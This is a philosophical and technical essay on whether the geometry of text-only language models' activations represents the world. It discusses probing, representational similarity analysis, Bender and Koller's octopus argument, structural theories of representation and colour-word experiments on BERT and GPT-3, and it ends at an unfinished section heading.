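# Structural resemblance between language model feature geometry and the world

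## Text-only models and the question of what their states are about

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It computes long lists of numbers as it processes each word. When researchers treat these lists as points in a space, the points for related words often form a recognizable arrangement. Words for similar colours lie near one another. A simple formula can recover a rough map from the points for city names and a rough timeline from the points for historical figures. The distances, directions and shapes formed by such points are the model's *feature geometry*.

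The finding is puzzling because many of the models are *text-only*. Their training data, inputs and outputs all consist of text, so they have had no contact with a colour or a city. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the models' states are about colours, cities and dates, or only mirror regularities in what people have written.

### From text to points in a space

Language models work on *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the standard training procedure, next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

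P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the model should give most of the probability to "be". The training algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, usually −log P(actual token), which is zero if the model gave that token probability 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. It then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to reduce the penalty. Repeating this over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words produces a *base model*, which continues text plausibly and does little else. Chatbot developers then tune the base model on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, a stage called *post-training*.

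Almost all current models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers) that is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then updates that vector by mixing in information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the updated vector at "it" includes information from "class". The vector that a layer computes for a token is an *activation*. Llama-2-7B, Meta's 2023 model, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

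An activation can also be treated as a point. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the usual approach, in which each unit of a layer supplies one axis and a pattern of activity across the layer is a position along all the axes. Researchers can then compare how close the points for different words are. Most names span several tokens, so researchers often use the activation at the last token, which can include information from the earlier ones.

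*Static embeddings* are older and much simpler. Programs such as Word2Vec and GloVe record which words occur near each other in a large body of text and compress that record into one vector per word, typically of 300 numbers. The vector does not change with context. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives the example of "sharp", which has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". A whole name or sentence is represented by the average of its words' vectors, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same representation.

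Static embeddings are useful as a control because they are so crude. Any structure they contain was available from word associations without further computation. Barenholtz treats them as a lower bound for transformers, which learn from far more text and can capture associations that depend on context.

### Two ways to measure a geometry

Nobody can look at a space of 4,096 dimensions, so claims about its shape depend on statistical tools. The commonest is the *linear probe*. Suppose a researcher has the activations x₁, …, xₙ for n city names, and each city's latitude yᵢ. Ridge regression, the usual choice for numerical targets, looks for a list of weights w and a constant b that make the following sum as small as possible:

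Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term measures how far the predicted latitudes are from the true ones. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without this penalty, a probe with 4,096 adjustable weights could fit a few hundred cities perfectly by chance.

For the same reason the score that counts comes from cities that the researcher kept out of the fitting. That score is R², the share of variance in the target for which the predictions account:

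R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the predicted latitude and ȳ the mean latitude. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Some probes do worse than that and get a negative score. Longer vectors give a probe more numbers to predict from, so when Barenholtz compared transformer activations with static vectors, he repeated the test after compressing the activations to 300 numbers. The probes were almost as accurate on the compressed activations.

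A high R² on new cities shows that position along some direction in activation space tracks latitude, but not that the model uses that direction. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations mid-computation and see whether the output changes accordingly.

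The neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced *representational similarity analysis* in 2008 to compare measurements of very different kinds. It doesn't require fitting a formula. Researchers measure the distance between every pair of items inside the model and between the same pairs in some outside domain, then correlate the two sets of distances.

In a simplified example, the activations for three colour words have only two numbers each, with red at (0, 0), orange at (3, 0) and blue at (0, 4). The example also uses invented figures for how different the colours look to people.

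| Pair | Distance between activations | Distance between colours |
|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 3 | 20 |
| red and blue | 4 | 60 |
| orange and blue | 5 | 70 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.94. Swapping the positions of orange and blue lowers it to 0.19. Three words are far too few for a real study, because assigning these words to these points at random would reach 0.94 one time in six.

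The match in this example is between two patterns of similarity. The activations are not coloured, and shifting or rotating all three points together would not change the result. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, calls this a second-order similarity. A first-order similarity would require the vector for "dog" to share some property with dogs, which no one in the debate claims.

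Probing and similarity analysis can disagree about the same model. A probe may find latitude along one direction even when the other 4,095 dimensions have nothing to do with geography. Similarity analysis uses distances across all the dimensions, so it may find no match if something other than geography dominates them.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. On a paper map, the vehicle is the arranged ink and the content is the terrain. In a language model, the vehicle would be an activation, or a relation among activations, and the content would be whatever that state is about, if it is about anything. Probes and similarity analysis describe vehicles and show which things outside the model they correlate with, but a vehicle may correlate with many things it is not about.

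*Distal content* concerns things in the world, such as a city or the colour of a surface, and *textual content* concerns words and their patterns of use. Williams notes that researchers have credited language models with both. Some posit representations of space, time and relations between colours, while others posit representations of tokens, parts of speech or distributions over words.

The distinction between distal and textual content matters when the texts are wrong. Suppose that every guidebook and news story places a certain village on the wrong side of a border, and that a model's state for the village's name matches these texts. The state is mistaken if it has distal content, but accurate if it has textual content, since it then concerns how people write about the village. Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey requires any theory of representation to allow for error, since a state that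 could never be wrong about something does not represent it.

### The octopus

The best-known argument that a model cannot learn how language relates to the world from text alone comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define *form* as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, and *meaning* as a relation between forms and something outside language. This relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that speakers can use e to evoke. For example, the intent behind "Open the window!" involves an actual window. A corpus contains the expressions but not the intents, so a learner trained only on a corpus has no signal from which to learn how the two are paired.

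They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who has never seen the islands, taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is very good at statistics. He notices which words appear in similar contexts and eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then he cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

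O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to write that sort of thing. But O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, and could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. When a bear chases A and she begs for help making a weapon out of sticks, O has nothing useful to send.

The story contains two claims, which have fared differently. One is a prediction about behaviour, that the octopus will eventually give himself away, and it has held up poorly. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" But Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, although the systems that do so have generally been through post-training, so they have not learned from form alone.

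The other claim is that the words of O, the octopus, connect with nothing outside the cable, however apt they are. Better replies do not refute this, and Bender and Koller point out that more text doesn't either, since the octopus may listen for as long as it likes. They grant that neural networks capture similarity of meaning, but call this only a weak reflection of meaning itself. Their argument is strictly about understanding language, a narrower matter than whether a model's internal states represent things in the world, but Williams observes that the same difficulty arises for both.

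Structural resemblance seems to offer a reply to the octopus argument. Williams suggests that the argument is strongest if we assume that only causal or informational contact can tie a state to an object. A model does have some indirect contact, because its states respond to the word "coconut" and people sometimes write "coconut" when coconuts are around. But people also write about absent, past and fictional coconuts, so the link is loose. Resemblance seems to need no such link. If the pattern of similarities among the octopus's signals matches the pattern among things on the islands, there is a best alignment of the two patterns, and it pairs "coconut" with coconuts.

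Søgaard supports this argument by pointing out that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning the vector spaces of two languages, without any translated examples. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only relations between snippets of text. Bender and Koller had already conceded in 2020 that translation learned this way would seem to contradict their conclusion if it ever matched the accuracy of supervised systems. They suggested that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding.

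Bender and Koller have the stronger argument in this exchange. Aligning English with German shows that the two communities use their words in parallel patterns, but it links form to form. Søgaard's own terminology is compatible with this. He claims empirical support for *weak* referential semantics, a match with some other representation of the world, and distinguishes it from *strong* referential semantics, a connection to the world itself.

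The argument covers only learners limited to form, and many current flagship models also take images. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a component of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. A match between that model's geometry and how things look would be much less surprising than in a text-only model. The puzzle therefore concerns models, or stages of training, limited to text.

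### Two readings of a match

On the *distal reading*, a model's geometry is about the world. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human like intelligence*, defend the general idea that a sufficiently powerful learner exposed to language "learns a compressed model of the world". People write about a world with a definite layout, so a system that has to predict their writing may do best by reconstructing that layout.

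On the *textual reading*, the geometry is about patterns of words, and those patterns happen to match the world. Barenholtz explains that they match because texts about places in the same region share terms for language, culture and weather, and texts about historical figures use the vocabulary of their eras. A model that tracked only which words occur together would therefore still place nearby locations close to each other, and likewise people from the same era. Williams sets out the logic using colour. The model's states may correspond to the statistics of colour words, which correspond to the colours. The states would then correspond to the colours too, but only as a side effect that doesn't explain why the model succeeds.

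Coincidence, a third possible explanation, is implausible when a probe succeeds on thousands of names that were not used to fit it.

The word patterns that the textual reading appeals to may be abstract and highly compressed. The reading does not claim that a model tallies how often "dog" follows "The best pet is a", a picture that Beckmann and Queloz describe and reject. They also note, in support of the textual reading, that any system that predicts text efficiently must contain internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text, so finding such a variable does not yet show that it is *about* its counterpart in the world. If that is right, both readings predict the resemblance, and finding another instance of it favours neither.

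The training objective does not settle what a model's states are about either. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can only have states about tokens, because it mistakes the pressure that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. A model might work out where a city is as a step towards predicting the next word, or it might go straight from one class of words to another.

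Evidence about how a model uses its states could separate these readings, together with cases where the words suggest something false about the world. Barenholtz recommends testing items whose location or date differs from what their names and neighbours would suggest. Philosophers who ground content in structure similarly require that the system exploit the resemblance and succeed because of it.

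## Structural theories of representation: when a resemblance fixes content

A paper map guides a driver because the distances between its dots match the distances between towns. According to *structural theories of representation*, a match of this kind can help explain how states of a brain, and perhaps of a machine, come to be about the world. These theories matter for language models because probes and similarity analysis find such matches. But almost all philosophers who defend a structural theory deny that a match is enough by itself to give a state its content, partly for mathematical reasons.

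### Relation-preserving maps

Call the candidate vehicles, such as the activations for city names, v₁, v₂ and so on. V is a relation that holds between some pairs of vehicles, and H is a relation that holds between some pairs of outside items. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, takes over a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A *structural correspondence* exists if some function f assigns an item to every vehicle, leaves no item out, and meets this condition for every pair of vehicles:

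V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

On a road map, f takes each dot to its town. If V is "less than 1 cm apart" and H is "less than 10 km apart", the condition requires two dots to be less than 1 cm apart exactly when their towns are less than 10 km apart.

If f never assigns the same item to two vehicles, the correspondence is an *isomorphism*, and there must be as many vehicles as items. A *homomorphism* drops that requirement. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, explains why the looser notion is more useful. Imagine a thermometer whose column rises from 0 to 100 cm in steps of one centimetre. It has 101 possible heights, but temperature varies continuously, so no one-to-one pairing exists. Assigning a whole range of temperatures to each height still preserves order, since a taller column always goes with a higher temperature. (Maley's function runs from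 the world to the vehicles. In Shea's definition it runs the other way, and the slack allows two vehicles to stand for one item.)

"Isomorphic" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which relations have to match. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, gives the example of the whole numbers and the fractions. Mathematicians can pair them off one to one, but no pairing preserves order, because there is always another fraction between two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3. The two sets are therefore isomorphic only if order doesn't have to match.

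Søgaard's second-order similarity is what the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman called *second-order isomorphism* in a 1970 paper. They asked people to judge how similar US states are in shape, once from the names alone and once from outlines, and the two sets of judgments agreed closely. Shepard and Chipman proposed looking for a match between the relations among objects and the relations among their internal representations, rather than a resemblance between each object and its own representation. The representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light.

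In a later experiment that Isaac describes, Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler timed people judging whether two pictures showed the same solid object from different angles. The time increased linearly with the angle between the two views. Shepard could therefore match a relation in the mind to a relation in space without knowing what the mental images were made of. Similarity analysis does the same for activations, but it yields a correlation rather than a yes or no, and no measured geometry meets the exact condition above.

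### Why some match always exists

The main objection to resemblance as a source of content goes back to the mathematician Max Newman's reply to Bertrand Russell. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we can know the structure of the external world but nothing else about it. When we hear notes of different pitch, for example, we may infer that their causes form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but not what the causes are like in themselves. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this claim is almost empty. He explained sameness of structure by drawing a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who are acquainted. The drawing and the group have the same structure, although ink lines are nothing like acquaintance. We learn something about the group from the drawing because we know which relation the lines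 stand for. Russell claimed only that there is *some* relation under which the world has a certain structure, and there always is one if the world contains enough things.

Suppose we pair a model's activations for cheddar, brie, feta and gouda, in that order, with Lisbon, Paris, Vienna and Kyiv, which run from west to east. Let V be the relation that each activation has to every later one in the list, and that holds between no other pairs. V then holds from one activation to another exactly when the first one's city lies west of the second's, so the pairing is an isomorphism. Any other pairing would also be an isomorphism if V were defined to match it.

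The trick works because logicians count any set of ordered pairs as a relation. Four items form 16 ordered pairs, including each item paired with itself, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations on them. These include every structure that four things could have. Therefore, if we learn that the cheese activations correspond to the cities under some relation, we learn only that there are four of each.

Newman considered excluding relations like V, which are just lists, as "fictitious". This doesn't solve the problem, because once things have names, it is easy to find relations that are real but useless. His example has four events named a, α, β and γ, and a structure in which the first is related to each of the others. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation with that structure. To exclude it, Russell would have had to separate important relations from trivial ones, although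 he claimed to know nothing about them except which things they hold between. Newman concluded that Russell had to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation in the external world, such as causal proximity. Russell seemed to concede in a letter of 24 April 1928, although *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini, 2018) argues that the printed letter is missing a crucial "not".

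This objection rules out inferring that a model's states are about the world just because some correspondence exists, but it does not make measurements of feature geometry trivial. In a similarity analysis, researchers choose the distance measure on each side independently of the match, so the match can fail, as it did when two of the three colour words swapped places. Searching for a direction that fits gives a probe some of the freedom that the objection relies on, but testing the probe on new cities removes most of that freedom.

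Isaac answers the triviality objection along similar lines. A claim of isomorphism concerns structure that both sides already have. Someone could invent a new order for the fractions that matches the order of the whole numbers, but this would not show that their usual orders match. Maley adds that magnitudes such as height have an order of their own. If we marked a thermometer with 0 °C at 12 cm, 1 °C at 44 cm and 2 °C at 5 cm, we could invent a relation between heights that made the marking a homomorphism, but the thermometer would not work.

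Isaac also wants a reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces it. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex of cats in the 1950s, they already knew that the lens and the wiring of the retina carry the layout of a scene into the brain. That justified looking for a correspondence before they discovered, by accident, that a moving edge made a cell fire. In a text-only model the mechanism is training, which links the world to the activations through what people wrote. Training therefore meets Isaac's condition under both the distal and the textual reading.

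None of these replies settles which internal relation matters. Distance between activations is a natural choice for a researcher, but the model's computation might not depend on it.

### Twelve months on a circle

Even if we fix the relation on both sides, a structure can match its target in more than one way. Suppose a model's activations for the names of the months lie at equal intervals around a circle, and someone has erased the labels. The distance between two points depends only on how many steps apart they are, just as the gap between two months in the calendar does. There are 24 ways to put the labels back so that every distance matches, because January can go at any of the 12 points and the months can run in either direction.

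January can go on any of the 12 points. February has to go next to January, which leaves two choices. March has to go next to February, and January already occupies one of the two neighbouring points, so only one choice remains. The same goes for every later month, so there are 12 × 2 = 24 arrangements.

Of the 479,001,600 ways to put twelve labels on twelve points, only 24 fit the structure. April can go on any point, with two arrangements for each. Even if we fix April's position, a mirror image swaps March with May and February with June, leaves April and October where they are, and preserves every distance. The structure also fits things other than months, such as the hours on a clock face and the twelve semitones of an octave, which form the same circle.

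Irregularities in a structure help determine which alignment is correct. If the summer months were closer together than the winter ones, most of the 24 arrangements would fail. Links to other words would also help, if the activation for "April" were closer than the one for "October" to the activation for "Easter". The world's cities are spread so unevenly that a complete set of distances between them probably matches the globe well in only one way. The structural reply to the octopus argument depends on such irregularities, because it needs the two patterns to have a single best alignment. Even a unique alignment would not rule out the textual reading, since word patterns that mirror geography share many of the globe's irregularities.

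Researchers know which activation goes with April because they produce it by feeding the model the word "April". This links each activation to a word. Whether the activation also represents the month depends on whether the word's reference carries over to the model's state, which structural resemblance was supposed to establish.

### What the theories add to resemblance

Structural theories differ mainly in what they add to a bare correspondence. Robert Cummins added the least in his 1990s work, where a representation's content depends only on its structure. Use determines only its *target*, the thing the system applies it to. Error is a mismatch between content and target, as when a hiker follows an accurate map of the wrong valley. The drawback is that a structure represents everything it matches, so the circle represents the clock face and the octave, among other things.

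In 1991, Chris Swoyer described what he called surrogative reasoning. For example, we can measure a route on a map and apply the answer to the road, because the pattern of relations in one mirrors the pattern in the other. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie require interpretation, by which they mean that the vehicle must change how the system is disposed to behave towards the object. William Ramsey used structure to decide which parts of a cognitive system count as representations. He thought that a component that works as a model of something counts, but a cell that merely responds to a stimulus does not. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that the similarity must be a cause of the system's success. Shea holds that a correspondence fixes content only if the system exploits it in performing some task. Philosophers have applied his condition to language models more directly than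 the others.

Nearly all of these philosophers use the example of *place cells*, which John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported in 1971. These are cells in the rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, that fire mainly when the rat is in one particular part of its surroundings. As Artiga explains, cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, so relations of co-activation among the cells correspond to relations of distance among the places. The cells do not form a literal map, because cells for neighbouring places are not side by side in the tissue.

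The rat appears to use this match between co-activation and distance. Before it sets off, the cells along a route can fire in the order in which it is about to pass their locations. Artiga, following Shea, supposes that the rat runs through several such sequences and picks the shortest. This is a simplified hypothesis, although Williams cites several models of route planning that work in a similar way. If it is right, the rat takes short routes because co-activation matches distance, and a poor match would lead it to take longer ones.

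Place cells also show how an organism can solve the symmetry problem. A square arena maps onto itself in eight ways (four rotations, each with its mirror image), so co-activation alone could not determine which corner has the food. But each cell also fires when the rat is in a particular place, which ties the cell to that location. A text-only model has only the names of places, and nothing ties its states to the places themselves in this way.

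### What it takes to exploit a correspondence

Williams draws on Shea to divide exploitation into two conditions. One is *causal sensitivity*, which requires later processing in the system to depend on the internal relation in question. Shea illustrates this with neurons that differ slightly in colour. Even if a person's neurons can be assigned to objects around her so that differences in hue mirror a relation among the objects, the hues represent nothing, because no process in the brain takes the colour difference between two neurons as input. The example of the cheeses and the cities fails the same condition, because V was a list of pairs that nothing in the model uses. Shea also wants the sensitivity to be systematic, so that the same relation has the same kind of effect whichever vehicles it holds between.

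*Success relevance* requires that the system succeed because the internal relation matches this particular outside structure. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's processing may well be sensitive to the distances between its activity patterns, but the asteroids have nothing to do with whether it catches flies, so its brain states are not about them.

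To judge whether a system has succeeded, we need an account of its task. Shea identifies the task by asking which outcomes natural selection or learning reinforced. A frog will snap at any small dark thing that flies past. The habit survived because most of those things were food, so a frog that swallows a pellet has failed, even though pellets also trigger snapping. For a language model, it is much less clear whether success means getting facts right or predicting likely words.

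Gładziejewski, Miłkowski and Shea suggest testing both conditions by strengthening or weakening the correspondence between the relations and seeing whether the system does better or worse. Artiga applies this test to a night-flying cricket with a cell that detects the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when ultrasound is present, and an injection raises this to 100 times. The cricket escapes as often as before, as long as the cell still switches on for bats and off otherwise. It was using the cell's two states, and the relation between them did not help it escape.

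Artiga's other example is a bee that learns to associate a colour with nectar. Suppose a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink. The bees form a strong link between pink and food, but the link matches no lasting connection in the world, and they go hungry when the paint wears off. Bees near a field of sunflowers form an equally strong link between yellow and food, and that link keeps leading them to food. Here success does depend on whether a relation inside the bee matches one outside it.

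Many cases that look structural fail the test. A light-sensitive cell that fires faster in brighter light has an orderly set of responses, but Artiga points out that we could describe the mechanism as a list that gives the cell's response to each light level and the downstream effect of that response. We could scramble the order of the responses without harm if each one stayed paired with the same light level and effect. Similarly, a language model could arrange its activations for cities in a map and still use each one as a separate entry that leads to its own continuations.

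### Detectors, content and thermometers

The most common criticism of structural theories is that they count too many things as representations. Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro, Marco Facchin, and Morgan (2013) in *Representations gone mental* have all argued that simple detectors meet the conditions for structural representation. Ramsey appealed to structure to separate real representations from mere triggers, but structure can't do that if a detector such as the cricket's cell qualifies.

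Artiga replies that the two sides mean different things by "exploit". He distinguishes five definitions, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

| Requirement added | Mechanism that meets it |
|---|---|
| The system uses vehicles that correspond to outside items | The cricket's ultrasound cell |
| It also uses the relations between the vehicles | The bee's link between colour and nectar |
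| Some component responds to those relations | Cells that detect when other neurons fire in step, which may mark two features as belonging to one object |
| The system performs several mathematical operations on the vehicles | An insect that finds food by comparing its present view with a stored one |
| It can do this without current input | The rat's place cells |

The critics are right about the first definition, and Shea's account corresponds to the third. But Artiga doubts that the stricter definitions show that structural representations are a special kind. As requirements are added, they seem to replace the correspondence as the explanation of why something is a representation. A rat planning a route through places it is not currently in would look like a case of representation on almost any theory. The added features also do not always occur together in nature. For example, a body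 clock can keep time for days without daylight, although it is otherwise a simple detector.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to distinguish genuine representations by their structure. It matters less here because Artiga explicitly sets aside the question of what gives a representation its content. A philosopher could accept everything he says and still hold that, when a system exploits a correspondence, the correspondence helps determine what the system's states are about. But Artiga does show that "the model uses its map" is too vague a claim to test until someone specifies the kind of use.

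Miguel Segundo-Ortín and Daniel Hutto accept that animals and people exploit similarities, but deny that doing so involves representation. A key opens a lock because their shapes match, but the key is not a true or false description of the lock. Shea answers that attributing content is justified because it explains failure as well as success. If someone moves a wall overnight and a rat plans a route through it, we can explain the collision by saying that the rat's map was wrong. Segundo-Ortín and Hutto could reply that "the map no longer matched" explains the collision equally well. I don't think the example settles the dispute, but the objection to content applies to rats as much as to machines, so it gives no special reason to doubt that language models represent the world.

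Maley criticizes the classification of structural representation, arguing that it is the same thing as *analog* representation, the kind found in thermometers and hourglasses. In both, some magnitude in the vehicle goes up or down with the magnitude it represents. A map seems different only because it varies along more dimensions. *Structural and Analog Representation* gives the example of a greyscale photograph. The grey at each point varies with the brightness of the scene, as a thermometer's column varies with temperature, and positions on the paper vary with positions in the scene. Maley does not try to say what makes something a representation, so the proposal leaves open whether a model's states have content. Maley also reports that Facchin has since withdrawn the criticisms he published in 2021, on the grounds that they conflated different kinds of structural representation, of which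 he now counts at least four.

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, accepts Maley's preference for homomorphisms but distinguishes analog from structural representation. Mallory holds that a system of vehicles can have an analog format without any computation acting on the relations between them, but that the representation is structural only when some computation does so. Attention in transformers is the right type of operation. It computes the dot product of two vectors from the text, a number that tends to be larger when the vectors point in similar directions, and later steps depend on that number. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress the text so far into one vector and never compare the vectors for separate words.

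Attention compares tokens within a single text, but a similarity analysis usually measures distances between activations from separate prompts, such as one containing "red" and another containing "blue". Those two activations never occur in the same run, so the distance between them can't affect the model's computation, though each activation's own position can. If later layers read latitude off one direction, so that a shift of a given size changes the output in the same way wherever it starts, then the model is using its geometry much as we use a thermometer. Mallory's stricter standard would require the model to compare two cities in one text, for instance to work out which is further north.

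## Colour words and perceptual colour space

Colour is a convenient domain for testing structural resemblance because scientists had already measured how similar colours look. Their standard tool is CIELAB, a space with coordinates for lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. The distance between two points roughly tracks how different the colours look to people with normal vision, and a distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable.

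### Eighteen words and 330 chips

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) was the first detailed test. It used a survey in which 51 speakers of American English gave a one-word name to each of 330 Munsell chips, a standard set of colour samples. It tested BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by guessing hidden words, and ELECTRA, which learns to spot words that have been replaced. All three learned from text alone.

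The activation for "red" depends on the sentence around it, so the researchers put every colour word into the same three templates with the same set of objects ("the skirt is red", "i have a red skirt", "the red skirt is there"). They then averaged each word's activations over its 366 sentences.

The similarity analysis kept only the 18 most common colour words. Each word's position in CIELAB was the average position of the chips that people had given that name. The analysis converted each distance d into a similarity, exp(−0.001 × d²), because colours beyond a certain distance look entirely different. The similarity is 0.90 for colours 10 units apart and 0.08 for colours 50 units apart. The 18 words form 153 pairs, and Kendall's τ measured how closely the order of their similarities in CIELAB matched the order in the model. To calculate τ, every pair of words is compared with every other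 pair. τ is the share of comparisons in which the same pair is more similar in both CIELAB and the model, minus the share in which the order is reversed.

They also fitted a linear probe to predict each chip's CIELAB coordinates. A chip has no text of its own, so its vector was the average of the vectors for its names, weighted by how many people chose each name. If 40 of the 51 people called a chip blue and 11 called it turquoise, its vector was 40/51 of the "blue" vector plus 11/51 of the "turquoise" vector. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the chips and fitted the probe again. They reported *selectivity*, the share of variance explained with the correct coordinates minus the share explained with the shuffled ones.

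The static baselines were fastText vectors and vectors of co-occurrence statistics, which record how much more often than chance every other word appears within a few words of the colour word. The table gives results for the best layer of each transformer, with the controlled sentences as input.

| Source of the vectors | Similarity analysis (τ) | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, large | 0.24 | 0.76 |
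| ELECTRA, large | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| BERT, smallest version tested | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Co-occurrence within three words | 0.17 | 0.71 |

The match is real but modest. Shuffling the words' positions in CIELAB removed the significant correlations, but a τ of 0.24 means that BERT and CIELAB agreed on only about 62% of the comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. Abdou and colleagues found that the agreement came mostly from broad clusters, such as violet lying near purple and far from olive, and that the order within clusters did not match consistently. They concluded that large models capture the structure markedly better than simple ones. This is true when the simple model is raw co-occurrence counts, but BERT scored only 0.01 higher than fastText in the similarity analysis, which used 18 words.

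The probe's scores are weaker evidence about geometry, though they look much stronger. The 330 chips share a few names, so a held-out blue chip has almost the same vector as the blue chips used to fit the probe. The probe only has to learn which colour goes with each name, and it could do that even if the vectors for the 18 words pointed in arbitrary directions. The shuffled control does not rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link between names and colours. This would explain why the smallest version of BERT scores nearly as well as the largest on the probe but far worse on the similarity analysis, which has only one point per word.

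### Warm colours fit better than cool ones

On both measures, the match to CIELAB was closer for warm colours, such as red, orange and yellow, than for blues and greens. Abdou and colleagues linked this to a 2017 study by Edward Gibson and colleagues, who found that people across many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones. Gibson's group argued that this is because the objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured, while backgrounds tend to be cool. Abdou's group conjectured that the same bias passes into text and from there into the vectors.

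To test the connection they computed each chip's *surprisal*, which measures how hard it is to pick out chip c from the names w that people give it:

S(c) = Σ P(w | c) · log(1 / P(c | w))

If everyone uses the same name for a chip and that name covers 8 chips equally, the surprisal is 3 bits, rising to 6 bits if the name covers 64. In every model, the probe predicted chips with higher surprisal less accurately, though the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.17. Some of this is built into the method, since a probe given little more than a chip's name can't place the chip precisely when the name covers a wide region.

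Patterns in the corpus also predicted which colour words matched CIELAB well. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched worse, and words that modify many different nouns matched better. Sentences such as "the banana is yellow", which state an object's colour directly, made no detectable difference. In preliminary tests, models also trained on images or video gave similar results to text-only models.

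### New colours from a few examples

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) asked what a model could do with its colour structure. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, all text-only, without further training. A prompt listed 63 colours as RGB codes (the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen) with their names. Six were primary and secondary colours, and the other 57 came from one region of the space, such as the reds. The model then had to name the colour for a code from another region, such as a navy blue.

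The web has many tables that pair RGB codes with colour names, so a model might succeed from memory. The researchers therefore rotated the whole space, so that every name went with a wrong code but the relations among the colours stayed the same. In a third condition they assigned names to codes at random, which destroyed the relations. They ran parallel tests with text grids in which a single 1 among zeros marked a position or a compass direction. The model might see examples of north and east and then have to name south. The table shows how often GPT-3's most probable answer was correct for concepts missing from the prompt.

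| Domain | True pairing | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% |

The paper's prose gives over 40% for colours, but its table has 23%. The scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", but there were 367 colour names to choose from, and GPT-3's wrong answers were often close. Its answers were 96 units from the correct colour on average, compared with 175 for colour names picked at random. The GPT-2 models did little better on the true pairing than on the random one.

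*Representation in large language models* (2025) uses the rotated condition to argue that GPT-3 had learned a representation of the structure of colour space. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) suggests that GPT-3's geometry for colour terms may be nearly isomorphic to RGB space. An accuracy of 23% is too low to support near-isomorphism. The rotation rules out recall of individual pairs, but it doesn't show where GPT-3 got the structure. A model could have learned the layout from tables of true RGB values in its training data and adjusted it to fit the rotated examples, without extracting anything from the ordinary use of words like "red" and "navy".

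The experiment is relevant to the octopus, which had signals but no pairings of signals with things. If a model's concepts are already related to each other in the right way, a few pairings may be enough to link the rest to things. But the pairings in these tests were text, as Patel and Pavlick acknowledge, so GPT-3 connected words with numbers and grids rather than with anything coloured.

### Descriptions like "mysterious skyscape"

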